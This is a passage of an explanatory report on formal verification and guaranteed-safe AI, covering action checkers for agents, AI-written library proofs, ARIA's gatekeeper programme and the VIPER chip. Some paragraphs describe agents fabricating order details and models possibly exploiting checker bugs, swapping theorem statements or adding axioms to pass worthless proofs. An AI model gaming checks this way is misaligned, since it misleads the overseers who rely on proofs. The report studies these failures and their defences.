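| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 25.3% (4.7%) | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (2.9%) | 2.0 times as many |

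The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but fewer than 5% of tasks ended both complete and safe. Sah and colleagues call the extra burden the verifier tax. Even a 94% interception rate can leave many tasks unsafe, because one missed violation makes the whole task unsafe. If an agent proposes ten forbidden actions during a task and the checker has an independent 94% chance of catching each, it catches all ten only 54% of the time.

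In this study, checks did little to help the two models finish tasks safely. The rate of safe success was close to zero without checks and stayed the same or rose slightly with them. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled. Dantas and colleagues summarise the study as showing that enforcement reduces the rate of safe success, but the table doesn't support that.

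The checker was also a language model that made mistakes. After three rejections in a row, the system carried out the last rejected proposal anyway, although this happened in only 28 runs. A proved interface would block every violation of the rules it covers, but it would not make the agent more capable. In the airline test, GPT-OSS-20B broke a rule in every task it completed, so a perfect checker would have turned all those successes into failures unless the agent had found a way to complete the tasks within the rules.

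In the most common violation, the agent used customer or order details it had made up. Sah and colleagues suggest having an ordinary program check whether each detail came from an earlier lookup. This is a rule about the source of information, like those that CaMeL's labels enforce, and it needs no judgement about meaning.

Other results suggest that how much enforcement reduces an agent's task performance depends on what happens after a refusal. Agent-C improved GPT-5's results because it always produced a permitted alternative. ProbGuard, a monitor that estimates the chance of a coming violation, reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65% while they still completed 80% of their tasks. Most of this evidence is weak. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, and when they repeated their search, they found ten earlier studies they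 had missed. None of the 38 studies in their survey measured how much checking every step lengthens a whole task.

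## Proofs written by AI for 123 software libraries

The verified agent interfaces are small programs written with a proof in mind. Most of the software people depend on is larger, and its programmers never planned for proofs. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI could therefore object that proofs take far too much work to be of general use, and for a long time the evidence supported them.

### What a proof used to cost

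The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls the machine and keeps other programs from interfering with each other, so a fault in it can undo every other protection. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4's code does what its specification describes. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof is 200,000 lines long and took 20 person-years.

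The proof of the seL4 microkernel has 23 lines for each line of code, and the project verified about 435 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel's more than 30 million lines would take about 69,000 person-years. This estimate is probably too low, because seL4's designers kept the kernel small and simple partly to make the proof possible.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such components in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) between 2012 and 2017. Engineers rebuilt parts of the software of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter using seL4 and other verified components. Professional attackers who started with control of the onboard camera software failed to reach the flight controls in six weeks. This result is weaker than a proof in one respect, because another team might have succeeded. But the attackers worked on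 a real machine, where they could have exploited any false assumption in the proof.

Twenty person-years of proof work may be justified for a kernel that runs on many machines, but nobody would put that much work into an image decoder that two volunteers maintain.

### How a test becomes a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use for a common task, such as reading a document. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the reason for the project is that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough.

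All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Developers supply a short test program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions.

The project took its specifications from these test programs. A single test shows that the program does not crash on one input, and the corresponding theorem extends this to every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. Each program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code).

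A made-up program shows what such a proof involves. It reads the first byte of its input as a number n, then copies the next n bytes into a space that holds 100. A byte can be any number from 0 to 255, so n could be 200, and the program would then write past the end of the space and overwrite other data, which an attacker may be able to exploit. An attempt to prove that every write stays in bounds will fail, and where it fails shows the programmer what is wrong. If the programmer adds a line that rejects any n above 100, the proof is short. Counting from 0, the program makes write number i only if i < n. Since n ≤ 100, i is always below 100 and the write stays in bounds. This argument covers every input without anyone having to run the program.

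A fuzzer would find this fault almost at once, because 155 of the 256 possible first bytes trigger it. But if a fault appears only when eight bytes have particular values, random guessing at a million inputs a second would take almost 600,000 years on average to find it. Real fuzzers do better because they keep inputs that reach new parts of the program, but they still miss some faults.

OpenNET, a Russian technology news site, reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads structured documents, and was the same kind of fault as in the made-up program. Where Claude had to fix a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, which is good evidence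 that proof adds something to testing.

In two cases, the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To test that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known special cases. The researchers still needed ordinary testing to check whether their formal description matched the Python that people use.

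### Why an untrusted model can write the proofs

Claude is a black box and makes mistakes, but nobody has to trust the author of a proof if a checker can verify it, as with proof-carrying code. The checker here was part of Rocq, a proof assistant, which combines a language for proofs with a program that checks them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason. Even if only one in 100 of a model's attempts is valid, a sound checker rejects the other 99, which only waste computing time. The clinic's learned judge of harm gave no such protection against repeated attempts.

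The checker has to be correct, though, and Lean's has had faults. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether a model exploited such a fault.

A model could also get a worthless proof past a perfect checker by changing the statement it has to prove, or by adding an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof. Both are easy to guard against in mathematics. When Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A changed statement is harder to catch in software, which rarely has an agreed statement to compare it with.

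### How far the cost has fallen

OpenNET reports that Claude's proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. It puts the total at about 180 million lines, while Keles puts it at a billion. Even the lower figure is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. But length is a poor measure of difficulty, and the theorems for the libraries are weaker than the one for seL4. Most of them rule out crashes, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what it should.

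The work on Fermat's Last Theorem gives an idea of how much computing such proofs need. Claude produced 13 million lines in 11 days using about 6 billion output tokens, or roughly 460 per line. At that rate, a 600,000-line proof would take about 280 million tokens, and 180 million lines would take 83 billion. The true figures for the libraries could be very different, because proofs about programs are more repetitive than proofs in number theory.

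*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a project with a much smaller budget. Working alone with ordinary consumer subscriptions, Hickey directed a group of AI agents for five weeks. The agents produced application code, a verified compiler and the design of a small processor, which Hickey sent for manufacture. The agents' cross-checks and the proof checker caught about 250 numbered errors, and no incorrect proof got through.

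Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, does not expect the results to hold for everyone. Also, in the first processor design Hickey submitted, only 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from descriptions that the proof checker had checked. AI agents wrote the hardware code for the rest, with weaker checks.

The objection that proofs take too much work is therefore much weaker for programs like these libraries. A team that would once have needed years of expert work to write proofs for one small program can now produce them for more than a hundred existing ones. However, some useful properties still cannot be proved, and the theorems about the libraries hold only under conditions that most users do not meet.

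### From the modelled machine to real ones

Claude proved its theorems about compiled programs, meaning the instructions that the processor carries out, rather than about the source code that programmers write. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions, have many bugs, and a proof about the instructions does not rely on the compiler being correct. The same description of the processor also works for every programming language. However, the proof applies only to the processor and setting that the researchers modelled.

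| Condition in the proofs | Common situation outside them |
|---|---|
| A RISC-V processor | Most people use x86 or ARM processors |
| One thread, so the program does one thing at a time | Many programs run several threads at once |
| All code fixed in advance | Programs often load shared code when they start |
| Input under 64 megabytes | Files can be much larger |
| The library calls made by the test program | Other programs may call other functions, or the same ones in a different order |
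| Hardware that works as described | Memory can fail or come under attack, as with Rowhammer |

The limit on input can hide faults. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion, so a program that uses one to count bytes may work on files below 64 megabytes and fail on a file of 5 gigabytes. Threads can cause the same problem as the payment agent's two simultaneous requests.

Moving the proofs to a more common processor is hard but possible. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of a function that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. The version in the simple library used for the RISC-V proofs has 14 instructions, 4 of which are jumps. The version that glibc, Linux's usual C library, uses on the x86 processor under study has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. It is faster, but a proof has to cover every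 path through it.

Leip and colleagues, at the security company Zellic and its partner V12, started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had published a proof that covers an x86 program from start to finish, including glibc's start-up code. Its narrow assumptions are that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, the operating system does not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash during start-up, before it reaches its main part, which readers might not expect from the description "end to end".

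Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The proofs cover unmodified code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones. One of the properties, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. Proving such properties is a much stronger result than proving the absence of crashes, because it connects the program's purpose to the instructions the processor carries out.

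The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. The trusted part is about 250 times shorter than the proofs, so a reviewer has much less to check, but it is still three times as long as the seL4 kernel.

### Correct specifications are now the scarce part

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but independent evidence supports it.

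For the 123 libraries, the researchers largely avoided the difficulty of writing specifications. They could use essentially one specification 239 times, because "never crashes" means the same for every program and developers had already written the tests that determine which functions to examine. Most other properties are particular to one program, so someone has to work out what its users want.

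*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model could write a program for either reading and prove it correct, but only the user can say which program is the right one.

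Experts also overlook mistakes in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required every common element to be in the result.

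An automatic check can find this kind of error by altering a known correct answer and testing whether the specification still accepts it. For example, the common elements of the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 are 2 and 3. If the answer is changed to 2 alone, a good specification rejects it, but the experts' version accepts it and is therefore too weak. In the full trial, checks like this found three specifications that reviewers had rated wrongly and two that contradicted the intended behaviour or themselves because of copying errors. Someone must still supply the correct answers, and the method can detect only the kinds of mistake that the alterations imitate.

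Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 problems that tests whether models can write verified programs. They found that the official specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the problems, although the people who compiled the set had accepted all 80 specifications. Specifications for real products may get more attention than those in a benchmark, but they are usually longer.

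People can judge AI-written programs more accurately with the right help. A system called TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. Lahiri reports that in a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The problems were short exercises, so the gain may be smaller for large programs.

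Hickey's method makes a finished theorem easier to read by having the agents restate it in simpler terms and prove that the restatement follows from the original. The restatement may leave out part of what the agents proved, but it cannot be stronger than the theorem. The method does not establish whether the theorem was worth proving, which Hickey leaves for people to decide.

Keles argues that cheaper verification has created a problem of trust. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, reviewers examined the specifications closely, and other people built on the results. Bugs still turned up in systems such as seL4. Keles roughly guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by 1,000, and nobody can examine so many specifications with the same care. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software verified and instead state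 which properties have been proved and everything the proof assumes.

This is sensible advice, and for many programs the list of properties will stay short. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can precisely define the job of an engine or a database, but no formula defines a good seat or a good user interface, which depend on taste and comfort.

### What the proofs leave open about Claude

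The theorems describe the libraries, not Claude, and would be equally true if a person had written the proofs. They therefore give no reason to expect that Claude will be honest in conversation, give good medical advice or write secure code when nobody asks for a proof.

The proofs do not settle whether all of the AI's work on the libraries was good. Suppose a model repaired a document reader by making it reject every document. The reader would never crash, and the checker would accept a proof that it never crashes. The maintainers would notice the problem only if they read the repair or ran their ordinary tests. The same applies to a repair that quietly removed a single feature.

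Such proofs can still make AI systems safer indirectly. Moon and Varshney's guarantee for agents depends on the operating system and the sandbox around the agent, which are ordinary software that engineers could now try to verify. Omohundro's defence against a hostile AI system attacking other computers also relied on proofs about each server, and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has turned towards cybersecurity. For these purposes, the effort of producing proofs is much less of an obstacle than it was when Dickson and Omohundro argued about it in 2024.

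## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

Britain's programme started with a broader aim than cybersecurity. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research unlikely to happen without its support, set aside £59 million to show that guaranteed safety could be practical. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). David Dalrymple, the first-named author of the 2024 framework, became the programme's director.

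In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) aimed to demonstrate an AI system with a proved limit on harm by the end of the programme, in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The system would have to outperform existing methods and cope better with disruption. Candidate fields included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

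### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple called the safeguard a gatekeeper. For an electricity grid, the workflow would go roughly as follows:

1. Copies of a leading general-purpose AI model, each trained further for its role, help engineers write a world model of the grid from scientific papers, measurements and conversations with experts. Another copy helps the people affected to work out a safety specification. People review every change.
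2. A training program turns a further copy into a controller for the grid. It rewards the controller for being easy to verify as well as for doing the job.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays below a chosen limit, from every starting condition that the world model allows.
4. A proof checker, itself proved correct, examines the certificate. The controller goes into service only if the checker accepts it.
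5. During operation, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model. A more cautious backup controller takes over when the verifier cannot show that the main one is safe.

The last step uses existing methods, and Dalrymple cites Black-Box Simplex and probabilistic shields as examples. The new part was to have AI do most of the modelling and proving.

The AI that helps write the world model and specification would have only about human ability, while the proof searcher and the controller could be far more capable. This division makes sense because people have to judge a specification, whereas a program can check a proof. The plan is weakest at the writing of the model and specification, because any mistake that people overlook there becomes an assumption that the proof checker does not test.

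Dalrymple was not certain that full proofs would be feasible, so a revised version of the plan, like the 2024 framework, also accepted a weaker guarantee. This required proof only that estimates of risk become accurate as computing time grows, and the plan accepted it on the condition that another program searched for the worst cases.

### A one in 10,000 chance of harm

Dalrymple gave a sample specification:

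P(someone is harmed when the AI acts, and the same person is unharmed when it does nothing) < 1/10,000

To apply it, a program runs the world model twice for each possible combination of chance events, such as storms and equipment failures. The AI controls the grid in one run and does nothing in the other. The combination counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed only in the run where it acts. Without this comparison, the AI would be blamed for injuries that no controller could have prevented, such as those from a lightning strike.

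The comparison has some odd results:

| If the AI does nothing | If the AI acts | Counts against the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people are hurt | The same 100 are hurt, although it could have saved them | No |
| 100 people are hurt | All 100 are saved, but someone else is hurt | Yes |
| One person breaks an arm | The same person dies | No, if "harmed" is simply yes or no |
| Nobody is hurt | One person is hurt | Yes |
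| Nobody is hurt | A million people are hurt | Yes, but no more than for one person |

The first row shows that the specification does not require the AI to be useful, so the designers would need a separate measure of performance. The last row is more serious, because a system with a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a national disaster would pass. Designers could add stricter limits for worse outcomes. They would also have to specify the period that the limit covers, because if it applies to each day separately, the risk over a year can reach 3.6%.

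Much also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Suppose the world model generates 100,000 equally likely days, and on 30 of them the AI's decisions leave a patient's home ventilator without power. The specification allows at most nine days that count, because ten would make the probability exactly 1 in 10,000. The same AI can pass or fail:

| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Of the 30 days, those when the patient loses power anyway | Days that count | Result |
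|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the grid, and it shuts down | 30 | 0 | Pass |
| The grid keeps yesterday's settings | 25 | 5 | Pass |
| Human operators take over | 10 | 20 | Fail |

Human operators are the most sensible comparison because they are the realistic alternative. But a world model that includes them has to predict their decisions, which is harder than predicting how a grid with fixed settings behaves.

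Records of past accidents cannot show on how many days the patient would lose power under the AI but not under the operators, because each day happens only once, under one or the other. If each would leave the patient without power on 30 days in 100,000, the number could be anything from 0, if they are the same days, to 30, if they are all different. It has to come from the world model, and nobody can check it directly.

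Dalrymple offered the formula only as an example, and the revised plan refers to research on how to measure harm. The formula leaves "harmed" undefined, and the medical chatbot showed how hard it can be to define such a word.

### Three doubts and a bargain between rivals

Dalrymple designed each part of the programme to answer a common doubt about guaranteed safety:

1. *Nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world.* Researchers would build a tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of their own fields.
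2. *Verified systems could not compete.* A team would train a controller for an important and complex system, at least in simulation. It would have proved limits on risk and still outperform controllers without them.
3. *Nobody would use them.* An organisation would keep a guarded system in everyday operation.

The programme's success was also meant to change how rival powers behave. They might agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems until those systems could protect humanity from hostile AI. Dalrymple thought such an agreement could be rational if reaching that point took less than 15 years and guaranteed systems provided more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime.

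These thresholds rest on a game with two players, each of which either keeps to guaranteed systems or uses unrestricted AI. The benefits of unrestricted AI are worth 100% if all goes well and nothing if there is a catastrophic accident. Dalrymple discounts future benefits by 5.33% a year, an American interest rate at the time, so benefits that begin after ten years are worth 59% of the total. If guaranteed systems provide 16.9% of the value during those ten years, they add about 7 percentage points, which makes the safe path worth 66%.

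A player who breaks the agreement gets the full benefits sooner but risks an accident. Dalrymple puts that risk at 50%, arguing that this is the least confident assumption. In a simplified version of the game, guaranteed systems never cause an accident and a player who breaks the agreement always wins the race. Breaking the agreement is then worth 50% of the full benefits, so keeping it is better only if the safe path is worth more than that.

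| Situation | Years needed | Value in the meantime | Worth of the safe path |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024, according to Dalrymple | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| The two thresholds | 15 | 5% | 49% |
| What people would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| What would then be true | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

The thresholds are therefore close to break-even, so a modest change in beliefs could make an agreement rational. But the result depends heavily on the assumed risk of an accident. For a player who puts that risk at 10%, breaking the agreement is worth 90%, and none of the situations in the table makes an agreement rational. Dalrymple's analysis also finds that players have a reason to break the agreement when they consider accidents unlikely. Impatience has a similar effect, and at a discount rate of 10% even the best case in the table falls to 49%.

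Even under favourable assumptions, an agreement is only one of two stable outcomes. A player who expects the other to race does better by racing too, so each needs evidence that the other is complying. Dalrymple wanted the tools to be public so that rivals could check the certificates for each other's systems. This would help with the systems a rival declares, but a certificate for one system cannot show that the rival has no second, unrestricted one.

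### Why ARIA changed course

The second doubt was the most expensive to address. ARIA (2025) offered one organisation an £18 million grant to do all the machine-learning work. Dalrymple had wanted this work done in secret, because a method for making AI reliably obey any specification would also make it obey a malicious one. Applications were due on 1 October 2025.

ARIA stopped the selection before choosing anyone. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. Dalrymple already thought the selection would probably end without a winner when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately.

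ARIA next cut back the planned trials in physical industries. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped its second call for such projects and let existing ones run to their scheduled end. The trials were meant to show a much safer way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA now considered that events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. If anyone can obtain such AI, a gatekeeper around one company's system does not protect people from other systems.

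Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million went to tools for modelling, specification and proof. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society harder to harm. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

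Cybersecurity came first because the need was urgent and software is easier to describe formally than most physical systems. A call for proposals that month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for three to six teams that would build verified software and one team that would attack it. The work runs in rounds of eight weeks:

- For six weeks, the builders write and verify a component, such as part of a defence for a power station's network. Each team has about two to four people and can spend around £200,000 a round on computing.
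- For one week, the attackers, who have been able to watch all the work, try to break it.
- In the last week, the builders study the results and choose their next target.

ARIA's reason for the attacks is that the specification may be incomplete, the builders may have overlooked a way to attack the system, and the trusted base may contain false assumptions. A week of attacks can find some problems of this kind that no proof checker would detect.

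ARIA argues that proofs could give defenders the advantage, since an attacker has nothing to exploit if a program can never do anything unintended. It limits this claim to attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine. It estimates that these account for 30–40% of the damage from cyberattacks, so even complete success would not prevent most of the damage, such as that done by deceiving employees or tampering with supplies.

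The new plan still depends on AI being fairly trustworthy. A checker can reject a bad proof from a hostile model, but people will also use AI to help write and review specifications. Ammann therefore lists as an open question whether leading models will stay reasonably easy to steer until 2030.

### What the funded projects have produced

The published results are mostly preparation for guarantees. In the pharmaceutical industry, a team led by the software company HASH interviewed more than 80 supply-chain specialists, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. Vilkinsons, who runs HASH, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the company is now developing and testing systems with chemical and biopharmaceutical firms and hopes to add probabilistic proofs of safety.

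A project at Oxford studies how to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries so that they help balance the grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main results from 2026. One is a learning method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the network's limits. The other is a finding that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by quickly reducing their processors' power use. Both could be useful, but the project presents neither as formally verified. Making its software work with a gatekeeper is still one of its aims.

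ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, which were to define common languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. A model of an electricity grid might need equations for voltage, probabilities for the weather and step-by-step rules for switches, and existing languages usually handle only some of these. The projects were meant to produce a single definition as long as a dissertation. At least seven had closed by September 2026, according to the same list.

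*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), which the programme partly supported, argues that progress in verifying neural networks increasingly depends on better programming languages. It does not demonstrate that a gatekeeper works.

The first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the agency has not yet announced the successful applicants and is still accepting proposals, which it reviews in quarterly batches.

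### Which doubts did the programme answer?

HASH's work offers some evidence against the first doubt, that nobody can specify safety in the real world, because it suggests that specialists can help build formal models of a complicated industry. But a model of how medicines reach hospitals does not yet specify what counts as harm, and none of these projects has published a specification of harm with a proof that a learned controller meets it. How people should choose acceptable risks, and how they can check that a specification reflects their choice, are still open questions in Ammann's plan.

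The programme left the second doubt untested when it cancelled the machine-learning work. Dalrymple's forecast that the necessary abilities would arrive anyway has partly come true, since Claude wrote proofs for 123 software libraries without help from ARIA's cancelled project. But those proofs concern ordinary programs, and don't show that a learned controller with a proved limit on risk can run a grid or a supply chain better than one without. Shields have sometimes improved a simulated drone's performance and sometimes reduced it, so the effect of such limits may vary by task.

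The third doubt, about adoption, has hardly been tested either. HASH's industrial partners show that some companies are interested, and the Oxford group argues that grid operators hold back from this kind of AI because it lacks guarantees. But interest is much weaker evidence of adoption than a guarded system in daily use, and ARIA dropped the call that might have led to one.

The hope that rivals would reach an agreement has fared worst, although no experiment refuted it. ARIA stopped relying on such an agreement because it judged that rivals had become less likely to reach one in time. Verified software does not need one, because a hospital or power company that installs it gains some protection whatever its rivals do.

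## The VIPER microprocessor: whether proof justifies trust

Forty years before ARIA's programme, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, designed a microprocessor that it intended people to trust with their lives because of a proof. The chip was called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability). Kershaw, who led the project, argued in *The VIPER Microprocessor* (1987) that computer control could prevent many accidents in aircraft and nuclear reactors, but that computers were not yet reliable enough to take charge of human lives. Microprocessors are too complex to test exhaustively, so VIPER's developers wanted a formal specification of the chip and a proof that its detailed design met that specification, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines*.

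RSRE's director called VIPER "the first commercially available microprocessor with a proven correct design", according to a newspaper report reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), an online forum. Around the end of 1987, the ministry licensed a small company, Charter Technologies, to develop software for the chip. In January 1991, Charter began legal action against the ministry, alleging that nobody had proved the design and that the company had wasted its money.

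### What the proofs covered

RSRE described VIPER at four levels, from the most abstract to the most detailed:

1. The top level states how each instruction changes the processor's memory and registers (its small internal stores).
2. The phase level divides each instruction into stages, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic.
3. The block level describes the main parts of the processor, such as the arithmetic unit, and how they connect.
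4. The gate level is the full network of logic gates, from which the manufacturers made the chip.

Proving the design required a proof connecting each level to the next, from the first to the last. Brock and Hunt reviewed the work for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) and found that only one of these proofs was finished.

| Levels compared | Work done | Outcome |
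|---|---|---|
| Top and phase | A hand proof, then a computer-checked proof | Proved, after corrections |
| Top and block | Computer-checked analysis of every type of instruction | Unfinished |
| Block and gate | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns covered every case |

Avra Cohn, of the University of Cambridge, produced the finished proof, which has more than a million elementary steps, in six months. Cohn found that RSRE's phase-level description checked whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one just fetched. RSRE had missed such errors in its own hand proof. These errors did not affect the chips, because the phase level existed only to help with the proofs.

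The finished proof did not cover arithmetic. Both descriptions contained the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so Cohn never had to work out what it did, and the proof would hold even for a unit that got every sum wrong. The chain of proofs also bypassed this one, because the next proof went directly from the top level to the block level.

That second proof did have to handle arithmetic. To add two 32-bit numbers, the top level extends each to 33 bits, adds them to get 34 bits and keeps the last 32. The block level adds the original numbers to get 33 bits and also keeps the last 32. A person can see that the results agree, just as 75 + 68 ends in 43 whether one writes the sum as 143 or 0143. But nobody had written the theorems about strings of bits that Cohn's proof program, HOL, needed, and other cases were less obvious. With limited resources, Cohn stopped there and gave the results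 to VIPER's designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

RSRE checked the gates with a method it called intelligent exhaustion. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so when one input is 0, a single test covers both values of the other. This saves many tests, but not for addition, where checking the carry from an n-bit adder takes roughly 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, or 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore tested the arithmetic unit in 4-bit pieces and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit. It later checked most of a revised chip with a better method.

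Even a complete chain of proof would have covered only what the top level described. That level left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when the memory fails to respond, although both matter for safety. VIPER was also supposed to stop if the sum of two positive or negative numbers was too large to store, but negative numbers never appeared in the formal specification.

Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". Hunt had designed and verified a different processor, so they were judging a rival approach. But Cohn, whose work RSRE had paid for, had already criticised the same claims, warning in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that treating them as assurances against design failure "could have catastrophic results".

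### A dispute about the word "proved"

Charter said it did not see Cohn's critical May 1988 report until mid-1989, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) passed on in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. An Australian company building a railway signalling system around VIPER also threatened to sue. The ministry replied that the dispute was about the interpretation of words.

In May 1991, the minister Kenneth Carlisle gave Parliament a fuller defence of VIPER (Hansard, 1991). He said that theoreticians disagreed about whether it was "proved", but that nobody had found an error in its design and that it had been tested more rigorously by its makers than any commercial rival had been. He added that the ministry did not use VIPER in any of its own safety-critical systems.

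MacKenzie and colleagues predicted in 1987 that a court might soon have to rule on what a mathematical proof is. Charter's case nearly led to such a ruling, but the company went out of business before the High Court could hear it. *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof* (MacKenzie, 2006) distinguishes two things that specialists call proof. In a formal proof, every step applies a fixed rule of logic, so a machine can check it without understanding it. A rigorous argument is one that convinces the relevant specialists, and almost every proof in a mathematics journal is of this kind. There is a rigorous argument that VIPER's two ways of adding agree, but Cohn had no formal proof that they do.

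MacKenzie believes the court could hardly have avoided choosing between such standards, but it might have done so by finding that the work met neither. According to Cohn, RSRE itself took verification to mean a complete formal proof, and by that standard the work was unfinished. It also fell short of the looser standard, because nobody had shown that the 6,000 patterns covered every case.

### Do proofs need readers?

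The dispute about proofs of computer systems was older than VIPER. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof through a social process, in which colleagues read it, look for mistakes, teach it and use its result in their own work, which exposes errors. They argued that proofs about programs cannot earn the same confidence because they are so long and dull that nobody will do this work.

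The argument that laborious proofs fit badly with real programs and specifications, which keep changing, still convinced the security researcher Richard Clayton in 2002. He made the point in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, his Times Higher Education review of MacKenzie's book on the subject.

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with 1,200 hours of computer time, and some mathematicians objected that no person could check the result. But the proof also required people to examine about 10,000 cases by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work, and nobody seemed worried about mistakes there, as Paulson (2023) points out in *When is a computer proof a proof?*

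A computer-checked proof exposed a mistake in RSRE's hand proof of VIPER that human readers had missed. This supports the main reply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, that a small proof checker can do much of the community's work of checking proofs. Nobody will read a million steps, but a program can check them all in the same way each time. Cohn suggested that researchers agree on a standard format for proofs, so that a second group could check them with its own software.

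*Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes ordinary mathematics in a way that reconciles the two sides. When mathematicians call a theorem proved, they mean they agree that a machine-checkable proof could be written, although none of them intends to write it. On this view, the social process was always partly a substitute for a check that took too much work. Now that AI can write formal proofs with little effort, this substitute is less necessary.

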